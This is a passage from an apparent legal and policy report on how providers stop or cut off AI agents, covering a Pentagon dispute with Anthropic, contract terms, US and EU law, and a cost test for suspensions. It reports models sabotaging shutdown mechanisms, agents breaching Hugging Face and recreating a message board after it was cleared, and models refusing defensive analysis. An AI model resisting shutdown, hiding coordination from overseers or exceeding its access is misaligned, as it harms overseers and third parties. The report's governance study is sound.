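Anthropic had a much better chance to challenge the Pentagon's decision than to challenge the June order. It had 30 days to ask for reconsideration, though only from the Pentagon itself. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, and Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The courts gave it an independent review, and Lin stopped much of the blacklisting while the case continued. Negotiation ended the June order much faster, which was better for customers who wanted Fable 5 back. But those customers had no part in the talks,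 and the talks left no judgment that would help the next provider or its customers.

The June order also singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to get rid of Anthropic. Both made it easier to suspect that officials held a grudge against the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that they were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI got to negotiate before releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order after releasing its own.

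In the Pentagon case, the government had a reason to treat Anthropic differently from suppliers that accepted its terms, but only when choosing what to buy. It justified the wider penalties by saying it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. A company that had objected to the same terms in private might have lost the contract without losing its other customers.

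Mayer Brown suggests a fairer approach to export controls, in which BIS would identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control that applies to every model with those features. A provider could then check whether it needed a licence before it released a model, and a court could check whether officials had applied the same test to the provider's competitors.

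## Does cutting off access stop an agent?

A provider can withdraw only the service it supplies, and an agent usually depends on several. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, for example, operators could move their agents to an older model the same evening. Even when a cut-off stops an agent, it can't undo the emails and payments the agent has already sent.

### From a warning to a terminated server

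Suppose the bookkeeping practice's agent pays the 30 employees of a bakery every Friday. It calculates their wages, sends the payments to the bank and records each one in the ledger. It leaves the payslips to another agent, which uses a different company's model. The table shows what would probably happen if the main agent's model provider or cloud provider intervened during this work.

| Measure | Tasks under way | Delegated sub-tasks | Stored data | People relying on the result |
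|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Continue | Continue | Unaffected | Notice nothing |
| Rate limit | Slow down, or fail partway | Slow down if they share the limit | Unaffected | Get the result late |
| Loss of a capability | Stop at the step that needs it, or take another route | Continue if they don't need it | Unaffected | Get part of the result, or a worse one |
| Revoked API key | Stop at the next request to the model | Stop if they use the same key | Still available to staff who can log in | Wait until the operator gets a new key |
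| Suspended model account | Stop for every agent on the account | Continue if they use another provider | Staff may lose past conversations and logs | Wait for an appeal, or for a move to another provider |
| Terminated computers | Stop at once | Continue on other computers | Unsaved work disappears; the rest depends on backups | May lose the service and its records |

A warning gives an honest customer time to fix a problem, but an agent that is paying the wrong people can keep doing so until someone reads the warning. Even a rate limit, which caps how many requests the agent can send, can delay payroll. If the agent misses the bank's Friday cutoff, employees don't get their wages until Monday. The limit doesn't apply to the payslip agent, which may still email everyone on Friday to confirm wages that haven't arrived.

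Removing one capability can be much more precise than cutting off access entirely. If the model refuses to produce payment instructions but still calculates wages, someone at the practice can check the amounts and make the payments by hand. If the provider instead switches the agent to a weaker model, the practice may not notice until the wages are wrong.

Revoking the API key blocks the program's next request to the model, but the program keeps running and still has the bank password. If the model has already returned a list of 30 payments, the program can send them all. Suspending the whole account doesn't retract that list either, and it may prevent staff from looking up what the agent ordered.

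*The Law of Stop* lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to other services, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. Terminating the program's server ends the program. But Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened.

### A half-finished payroll

An abrupt stop can also create new errors. The payroll program sends a payment, waits for the bank to accept it and then records it in the ledger. If the cloud provider terminates the server just after the bank accepts the eighteenth payment, the ledger shows only 17. When the practice restarts the program on Monday, it pays the eighteenth employee again and the remaining 12 three days late. If the practice has also lost the ledger, it may pay all 18 again.

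The practice could prevent the double payment by giving each payment a unique reference, if its bank rejects duplicates. The provider could also let the program finish and record the current payment before stopping it, which might take a few seconds. Perez compares this kind of stop to shutting down a chemical plant, where closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release the shutdown is meant to prevent, so trained staff follow a set sequence. A cloud provider doesn't know the right sequence for a customer's payroll, so the program's operator has to build it in.

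But a provider shouldn't always wait. If the agent were sending money to a thief, stopping it immediately would be worth paying one baker twice.

### Four questions about any stop

In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Nobody had pressed the marked stop button. Perez uses the case to show that having a way to stop something isn't enough, and asks four questions about any stop. What can people technically stop, and with what side effects? Who has the authority to stop it? What evidence is enough to justify a stop? Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing one?

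Anyone may stop a whole escalator with one button, and anyone can see the danger without special training. For the bakery's payroll, the model provider can block requests, the cloud provider can shut down the server and the bank can refuse payments, but none of them has the means or the authority to stop everything. They also see different evidence. The model provider might notice suspicious text, and the bank an unusual transfer. The bakery's owner may be the first to see that one of the "employees" doesn't exist, but the owner isn't the model provider's customer and may have no way to contact the provider.

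An agent also needs a reliable way to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Other agents resist legitimate orders. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

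Perez acknowledges that such experiments are stylised and don't show how common this behaviour is in real use. They are still a good reason to rely on controls outside the agent's reach, such as revoking its API key.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez's study of AI incidents used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently coded the other 1,400. Perez then resolved their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

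Perez counted 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases (80 per cent) as having no stop. This definition of a stop was strict, because withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counted the incident as one without a stop.

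Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay. Government agencies and officials ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Automatic mechanisms inside the system triggered 32. Platforms and infrastructure providers made the other 34, so the kind of cut-off a cloud provider can impose appears in less than 3 per cent of all the incidents.

Perez judged that the system could in principle have been stopped in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents where it wasn't stopped, somebody had the means to stop it but didn't use them. The other 632 lacked either the technology for a stop or a legal authority to permit or compel one. The proportions varied with the type of harm.

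| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

"Missing legal authority" can mean that nobody could force a company to switch off its own system, as well as that the company lacked permission to do so. The two models often coded such cases differently, since one coder may count a stop as available if the company could have switched the system off, while another may not if the company had no duty to. Their codes differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents.

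For systems that Perez classed as agentic, technical capacity was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in only five. The 30 cases are weak evidence that providers can't stop software agents, because 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian needs a better sensor, but a provider can interrupt a bookkeeping agent that calls a hosted model by refusing its next request. People stopped agentic systems more often than other systems, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for systems with no autonomy.

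The study has serious limitations. A stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported than a disaster. The models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases where the models' answers had matched, most of them difficult, and changed five. The breakdown by type of harm was not part of the original plan.

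The finding about legal authority also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing legal authority would fall from 80 to about 41 per cent. The finding that most systems kept running doesn't depend on this rule, so it is much more robust.

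### Whose agents were they?

During the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face couldn't ask a model provider to cut off the agents because it didn't know which model they used, so it could rely only on its own controls. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the machines the agents had entered.

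OpenAI was running the agents in a test and could have stopped them directly. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI cleared a message board that the agents had improvised and resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents recreated the board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

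*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July, eleven days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It announced its responsibility on 21 July.

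By then Hugging Face had reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That may be right, but OpenAI still had to explain why it hadn't stopped the test in June.

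In a 37-page report published in August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an outside review. This was unusually open, but OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the June decision, and the reviewers could not penalise OpenAI. State attorneys general have more power to demand answers. Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena that month, and others asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported.

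### When other models and hosts remain available

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, Forlini reports. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It then finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

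Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to switch models in an emergency, but many companies don't. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need advanced tools within hours or even minutes, not after a vetting process, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). A well-prepared attacker can switch models too, so a refusal may hinder an honest customer with no alternative more than it hinders a determined criminal. Hugging Face didn't object to safeguards on hosted models, though, and these may still stop less capable attackers.

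A single host can likewise cut off only what happens on its own systems. OpenAI's agents worked from many short-lived computing environments and moved their control system between public services. They also broke into accounts at four outside services. Each service could have closed the account it hosted, but the agents might have continued from somewhere else.

Providers can do more if they act together. Antivirus companies, domain registries and others cooperated against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. But their cooperation was voluntary, and Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Even when many providers refuse service, the effect may not last, as Parler's return showed.

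When other models and hosts are available, a cut-off by one provider therefore mostly delays the agent, and the length of the delay depends on the operator. A fraudster with a spare model and server might resume in minutes, while the bookkeeping practice might need several days to adapt its program to another model and check the results.

A short delay can still help if someone uses it. If a model provider cuts off the practice's agent because of forged invoices, it should tell the practice immediately, so the practice can ask the bank to hold payments that haven't gone through.

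## What must a provider do by law before cutting off a customer?

In the United States, a provider mostly has to follow its contract, and standard contracts require little of it before a suspension. European Union law gives many customers of hosting companies the right to be told why they were cut off, but that right probably doesn't cover customers who only send requests to a model. Under either system, a customer cut off because of a false positive may struggle to show that the provider broke any rule.

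### What the contracts promise

A suspension stops the service while the contract continues, and a termination ends the contract. Providers usually give customers 30 days to correct a breach before terminating, but a suspension stops an agent just as completely as a termination does.

The table compares the customer agreement of AWS (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses, and Google's rules. OpenAI now uses an agreement dated 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The Google row combines Google Cloud's suspension guidelines with a termination clause that ConductAtlas quotes from an older version of Google's terms.

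| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Notice of suspension | Termination for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, possible fraud or legal liability, material breach, unpaid bills | Can suspend immediately upon notice | After 30 days to fix the breach, or at once in some cases |
| Google Cloud | Breach of its terms, unpaid bills, suspected fraud | Email explaining how to appeal | After 30 days, or at once if Google reasonably decides that nobody can fix the breach |
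| OpenAI | Legal requirement, breach of its terms or policies, security emergency | Reasonable efforts to notify first, unless it reasonably needs to act sooner | After 30 days to fix the breach |
| Anthropic | Risk to its services, breach of its rules, legal ban, materially higher costs | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | After 30 days' notice describing the breach |

AWS and Anthropic need only a reasonable basis to act on most of these grounds. AWS can suspend a customer if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent. A provider can therefore be wrong without breaking its contract, as long as the evidence looked convincing when it acted. The rules can also be vague. Goodman (2024), in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, notes that AWS prohibited content that encourages "serious harm" without defining the term, while Oracle, another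 cloud provider, banned the promotion of "unwelcome or unsociable activities".

AWS has narrowed the clause that defeated Parler's contract claim. In 2021, AWS could terminate a customer's contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the customer. Now the problem must also be impossible to fix, or the customer must have failed to fix it within 30 days of the suspension. Under the current terms, AWS could still have taken Parler offline overnight by suspending it, but Parler could have argued that it had 30 days to improve its moderation before losing the contract.

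AWS can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request doesn't have to be an order, so AWS could cite this clause if officials informally asked it to drop a customer.

When Anthropic terminates a contract for breach, it must describe the breach, but its suspension clause doesn't require an explanation. The clause also sets no maximum length for a suspension. It requires only reasonable efforts to restore access as soon as possible after the cause is cured, and a customer who doesn't know the cause will find it hard to cure. Anthropic can also suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong if serving it becomes materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers withdraws something Anthropic needs.

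Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, policy violations had to be "repeated or material" to justify suspension, and OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the problem first. OpenAI dropped both protections in the May 2025 version, but promised to cooperate in restoring access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem.

The US government gets better terms. Under the version its procurement agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI can suspend service only because the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. A violation of OpenAI's usage policies is not enough. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract during a dispute. This shows that OpenAI can accept stricter limits on suspension, at least for a customer with enough bargaining power. But the government is easier to identify and less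 likely to commit fraud than someone who has just signed up with a credit card, so OpenAI might reasonably choose not to offer these terms to everyone.

### Data and damages

After a cut-off, a customer may have limited time to recover its data. AWS normally keeps a customer's content for 30 days after termination and lets the customer retrieve it once it has paid its bills, but doesn't promise this after terminating for cause. Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later. Nine months should be enough for most appeals, since Google expected its staff to answer most of them within two business days, according to a 2024 copy of its help page.

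AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all limit damages to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. Suppose a business pays $2,000 a month for a model, and a mistaken suspension costs it $100,000 in lost orders. The cap would be $24,000, and the business might recover much less because its loss is mostly lost profits.

Anthropic goes further and excludes all liability for the consequences of a suspension that its terms allow. If the suspension met the contract's conditions, the business in this example would get nothing. If Anthropic had no reasonable grounds, the business could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still face the general cap. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but an ordinary software error would probably be neither.

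These limits leave providers with little financial reason to avoid mistakes, beyond the risk of losing customers. But under unlimited liability, a provider that might owe millions for suspending the wrong account could hesitate to act against real abuse.

### When does a company have to follow the Constitution?

The US Constitution bars the federal government and the states from taking someone's life, liberty or property without due process. Judge Lin could apply this rule to the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic because the government made the decision. The rule doesn't apply when Anthropic suspends a customer on its own initiative.

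A private company has to follow the Constitution only if its conduct counts as "state action". In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running public-access television channels in New York was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it and state rules governed the channels. A company's conduct mainly counts as state action when the company performs a function traditionally reserved to government, when the government compels it to act, or when it acts jointly with the government. Renting out servers isn't a traditional government function, so a cut-off customer would usually need to prove compulsion or joint action.

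Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is responsible for a private decision if it used coercive power, or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Merely approving of the decision isn't enough. The government is probably responsible if an official threatens to end a cloud provider's government contracts unless it drops a customer. A polite phone call probably isn't enough, unless the circumstances make a threat obvious.

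Suing the official may be easier than suing the provider. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade companies, but may not coerce them into punishing someone's speech. The NRA didn't have to show that the insurers had become part of the government.

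It is hard to prove that government pressure caused a provider's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), several people whose posts social media companies had restricted sued federal officials who had urged the companies to act against misinformation. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they hadn't shown a sufficient link between the officials and the restrictions, partly because the companies had their own reasons for restricting such posts and had begun doing so earlier. WikiLeaks would have had a similar problem in 2010, since Amazon said it had removed the site for violating its terms.

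The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that a cloud provider may become such an agent if it has no independent purpose for monitoring customer data. A model provider that scans requests for fraud has its own purpose, but one that reads customers' files only because a regulator told it to could count as a government agent. Even then, a customer's successful challenge to the search wouldn't necessarily restore the account.

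### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many lawsuits about other people's content. One provision bars treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Another protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that a service considers objectionable, even if the material is lawful. A cloud provider that dropped a website over its content could invoke both.

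Section 230's protection fits the bookkeeping practice's agent less well, because suspending an agent over a suspicious pattern of logins isn't obviously a decision about published material. Section 230 also may not excuse a company from its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states let users pursue contract claims against Meta over scam advertisements, because the alleged duty came from Meta's promises rather than its role as a publisher. A customer who was denied a promised notice period would therefore have a better case than one who only thought the provider should have tolerated its content.

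Providers could also use the First Amendment to challenge a law that forced them to keep a customer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies moderated posts. The majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive, but sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding how the laws applied to every kind of service. A company that rents out servers doesn't arrange its customers' files into a feed, so its argument would be weaker.

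A model provider has a somewhat better argument, because it trains its model to answer in particular ways. But Anthropic agrees that customers own the model's outputs, and warns that the outputs may not match its views. It would be hard to argue that an instruction to enter £412 under supplies expresses Anthropic's opinion. *Moody* didn't settle whether a model's answers are its developer's speech.

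The Texas and Florida laws also made platforms explain individual decisions to remove posts, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to examine whether those requirements unduly burdened expression. A rule requiring a cloud provider to name the term a customer broke would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to keep serving the customer.

### The right to compute

Montana passed the first American "right to compute" law in 2025. It limits government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. These restrictions must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts also apply this demanding test to some restrictions on speech.

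If Montana banned small businesses from running AI agents, a bookkeeper there could use this law to challenge the ban. The law protects the use of computers only from unjustified state interference, so it wouldn't help if AWS closed the bookkeeper's account.

Such a law protects the owners of computers but doesn't automatically protect the people who rent them. It might even help providers resist regulation. If a state required AWS to keep suspended customers online during an appeal, AWS could argue that the state was restricting how the company used its own computers. It's uncertain whether a court would accept that argument.

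### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union regulates some private cut-offs directly. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers "intermediary services", which include companies that transmit or store information for others. One kind of intermediary is a hosting service, such as AWS storing a company's private ledgers. A hosting service that also spreads its customers' information to the public, such as a social network, is an online platform.

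Article 14 requires all intermediaries to explain in their terms, in clear language, any restrictions they impose on information that customers provide, including how they use automated decisions and human review. They must enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to the rights of everyone involved. This duty gives a customer grounds to object if a host shuts down forty sets of ledgers because of one forged invoice.

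Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a customer because its information is illegal or breaks their terms. This applies to suspending accounts as well as deleting files. The host must state the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how the customer can challenge the decision. If the host has the customer's electronic contact details, it must provide the statement by the time the restriction takes effect. An email that mentions only a violation of the terms would not meet this requirement.

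But Article 17 doesn't require advance warning, and it has exceptions, including one for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. It also applies only when a customer loses access because of information it provided. That excludes suspensions for unpaid bills, and probably those imposed because the customer's owner is in an unsupported country.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge a decision through a free internal complaints process for at least six months after it is made. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by automation alone. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. These two articles don't apply to ordinary cloud hosts or, generally, to small platforms, so a business that loses its servers doesn't have the appeal rights of a user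 banned from a large social network.

### Is a model API a hosting service?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. The bookkeeping program sends an invoice to a model to get an answer, not to have the invoice stored. The model provider may keep a log for 30 days, but mainly for its own purposes. On this reading, a bare model API isn't a hosting service, so Article 17 doesn't apply.

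A customer could answer that the API receives the customer's information, holds it while the model works, and often offers storage as well. This argument is stronger if the customer has uploaded files for repeated use, because the provider stores those at the customer's request. The DSA could apply to that feature without applying to the rest of the API. It would be odd, though, if a business then had a right to reasons for losing access to its stored invoices but not to the model that reads them.

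Anthropic interprets the DSA as covering only parts of Claude.ai, but a regulator or court could disagree. Until one does, a customer who asks for an Article 17 statement after losing API access can expect the provider to dispute that the article applies.

### Two other European laws

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that reach consumers through online intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores. Article 4 requires the intermediary to give reasons before or when it suspends a business. If it ends the whole service, it must normally give 30 days' notice, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated violations. It must also give the business a chance to clarify the facts through the intermediary's complaints process.

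This would help a company if an app store removed the bookkeeping agent it sold to consumers there. It wouldn't normally help if the company's cloud provider or model provider cut it off, because neither connects the company with consumers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, with a transition period for some provisions. A business that wants to rely on Article 4 should therefore check whether the final version of the package has taken effect.

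Since September 2025, the Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. In the meantime, it must keep the service running and help the customer move its data. Charges for switching end in January 2027. The Digital Omnibus proposal would relax some of these rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers, mainly under older contracts.

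The Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch providers, but doesn't give them a right to keep their current one. It's also unclear how far customers can rely on the Act once a provider has suspended them and stopped the service it would otherwise have to continue. The Act covers software services as well as rented servers, so it may cover model APIs. Even then, customers who export their data would still have to adapt their agents to a different model.

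### One flag, two firms

A hypothetical freight broker with 25 employees uses AI agents to match shipments with lorries and email the drivers every night. The agents run on AWS and call Claude through Anthropic's API. At 2 a.m. an automated system flags the emails as spam and Anthropic suspends the account, leaving 60 shipments without a lorry by morning.

If the broker is in Ohio, it can demand that Anthropic follow their contract. It can ask for written notice, ask for its access back once it has resolved the problem, and argue that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds for the suspension. But it has no general legal right to reasons or an appeal. Constitutional due process doesn't apply unless the broker can show that government officials were responsible for the suspension.

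The broker must first notify Anthropic of the dispute and try to settle it informally. After 45 days, either side can take it to an arbitrator in San Francisco, which is far too slow for 60 shipments. Anthropic's terms let customers seek "equitable relief", such as a court order to restore access, though Parler's experience suggests getting one would be hard. The broker could argue that money can't repair its losses because the contract prevents it from recovering most of them, but a judge might reply that the broker agreed to that contract.

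If the broker is in Rotterdam, its contract is with Anthropic's Irish company, and an arbitrator in Dublin would hear the dispute under Irish law. The broker could also request a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA and, if Anthropic refused, complain to the Dutch DSA regulator, which could pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart. But the broker would first have to overcome the argument that a model API isn't a hosting service.

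The Rotterdam broker's position would be better if AWS had suspended the account because of files stored there. AWS would then clearly be a host, and would have to give the broker specific reasons and say whether it had used automation. It still wouldn't have to offer the formal complaints process that Article 20 requires of online platforms. The Ohio broker would have only its contract with AWS, which requires AWS to give notice of the suspension but not a detailed explanation.

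In both places, the broker can ask AWS for its own records while that account remains open. It should ask quickly, because the logs may show that the emails went to drivers who were expecting them.

The companies waiting for the 60 shipments generally have no contract with Anthropic or AWS, and AWS's terms disclaim any duty to support its customers' users. These companies would have to complain to the broker. If the broker had promised them delivery by a certain date, it might have to compensate them for their losses without being able to recover that money from Anthropic.

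## What would a fair procedure look like?

The freight broker whose agents stopped at 2 a.m. had few legal rights against Anthropic, whether the broker was in Ohio or Rotterdam. But a provider can treat its customers more fairly than the law requires. American courts have a test for how much procedure the government owes people before it takes something from them, and that test is a useful starting point for cut-offs by private providers.

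### The *Mathews* test

George Eldridge began receiving federal disability benefits in 1968. Four years later, he told the state agency in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then sent him a letter saying that his disability seemed to have ended, giving its reasons and offering him time to send more information. Eldridge disputed one point and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped after July 1972. He could have asked for reconsideration and, if that failed, a hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that the hearing should have come first. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), as FindLaw recounts.

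Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), part of an official guide to American constitutional law, lists the Court's three considerations. The first is what the person stands to lose. The second is the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, because recipients might otherwise lose their food and shelter. It thought disability recipients were usually less desperate. Their cases also depended mostly on routine medical reports, which made mistakes less likely. Anyone who won a later hearing received full back payments.

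An operator whose account is wrongly suspended usually gets no equivalent of back payments. The provider can restore the account, but it can't go back and run Friday's payroll, and its contract probably excludes liability for lost profits. By the Court's reasoning, this lack of compensation strengthens the operator's claim to be heard early.

The test is only an analogy, because the Constitution restrains governments, not private companies. When a city-owned utility in Memphis cut off customers for unpaid bills, the Court held that it had to give them a chance to be heard first. A few years earlier, the Court had held that a privately owned electricity company in Pennsylvania had no such constitutional duty. Unlike a benefits agency, a company may also have a legitimate wish to stop doing business with someone. The company's interest in spending less on support staff, however, deserves less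 weight than the public's interest in a working benefits system.

It is also less clear what a customer is entitled to. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise that regulators who want to approve AI models before release should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Providers could usefully do the same for their customers, because a contract that allows suspension on any reasonable suspicion gives them little assurance of continued access.

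Debt cases may be a closer comparison, since they involve two private parties. According to the Constitution Annotated, a law can let a creditor have goods seized before a hearing under three conditions. The creditor must put up security to protect the debtor, it must show specific facts to a neutral officer, and the debtor must then get a prompt hearing at which the creditor has to prove its case. A provider that suspends a customer before any hearing acts much like this creditor, but it usually puts up no security, shows its evidence to nobody outside the company and leaves the customer to prove that the suspension was a mistake.

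### When to suspend before hearing from the customer

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an automated system flags an agent for fraud. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent each hour if it is right, and *L* the customer's hourly loss if it is wrong. Suspending before a hearing is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

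If the flag has a 90 per cent chance of being right and a mistake costs the customer $5,000 an hour, the expected loss from suspending is 0.1 × $5,000, or $500 an hour. The expected benefit is 0.9 × *H*, so *H* has to exceed about $556. A provider should suspend an agent that may be stealing $10,000 an hour, but not one that may be sending a few unwanted emails. The answer depends heavily on *p*:

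| Chance that the flag is right | Hourly harm needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|
| 99% | $51 |
| 90% | $556 |
| 50% | $5,000 |
| 10% | $45,000 |

A provider can easily overestimate *p*, even when its detector is accurate. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 accounts are fraudulent. The detector catches 99 of them, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest accounts, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags are right, so *p* is about 9 per cent. The provider needs more evidence before it acts on most of these flags.

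The other two numbers can also be misleading. If a fraudster would resume elsewhere within minutes, the suspension prevents much less harm than the fraud causes. The customer's loss also depends on timing. A customer whose payroll agent is suspended may lose almost nothing on Tuesday but a great deal just before the bank's cutoff on Friday.

Faster review reduces the cost of a mistake whether the provider suspends the agent or leaves it running. In the example, suspending costs an average of $500 per flagged account for every hour until someone reviews the case, so reviewing after two hours instead of 24 cuts the total from $12,000 to $1,000. If the suspected harm were only $400 an hour, the provider should leave the agent running, at an expected cost of $360 an hour, and the same change would cut the total from $8,640 to $720. Those savings would pay for many hours of a reviewer's time.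 The provider should speed up review by shortening the queue, since a reviewer who rushes each case will probably make more mistakes.

### One user or the whole organisation

Suppose 20 employees of one company each run an agent worth $5,000 an hour, and the provider flags one of them. If it bans the whole organisation by mistake, the company loses $100,000 an hour, which raises the threshold in the formula from $556 to about $11,100.

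But that is still far too low, because the other 19 employees lose their agents even when the flag is right. Their losses come to $95,000 an hour. Once the provider counts them in both cases, the ban is worthwhile only if

0.9 × *H* > 0.1 × $100,000 + 0.9 × $95,000,

which puts the threshold at about $106,000 an hour.

The provider should also compare banning the whole company with blocking only the one employee. The company-wide ban costs an extra $95,000 an hour whether the flag is right or wrong, so greater confidence in the flag can't justify it by itself. The ban has to prevent at least that much additional harm. It might do so if a thief had taken over the company's administrator account and could keep creating new users, or if the company were a front for fraud. If an employee has simply asked the model for something forbidden, blocking that employee is enough.

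A court made a similar objection in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. As Perez recounts, a judge blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

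### The parts of a procedure

Notice and specific reasons mainly help correct *p*. The customer often knows something the provider doesn't, such as why its agent sent 300 similar emails in one night. In *Mathews*, the Court was reassured that benefit recipients got a summary of the evidence and could see their files, so they could address the exact point in dispute. For the freight broker, a useful notice would identify the agent and the time, name the spam rule, describe the suspicious emails and explain how to reply. The broker could then show that the emails went to drivers expecting work. For an unpaid bill or the wrong kind of subscription, the provider should give notice before the suspension.

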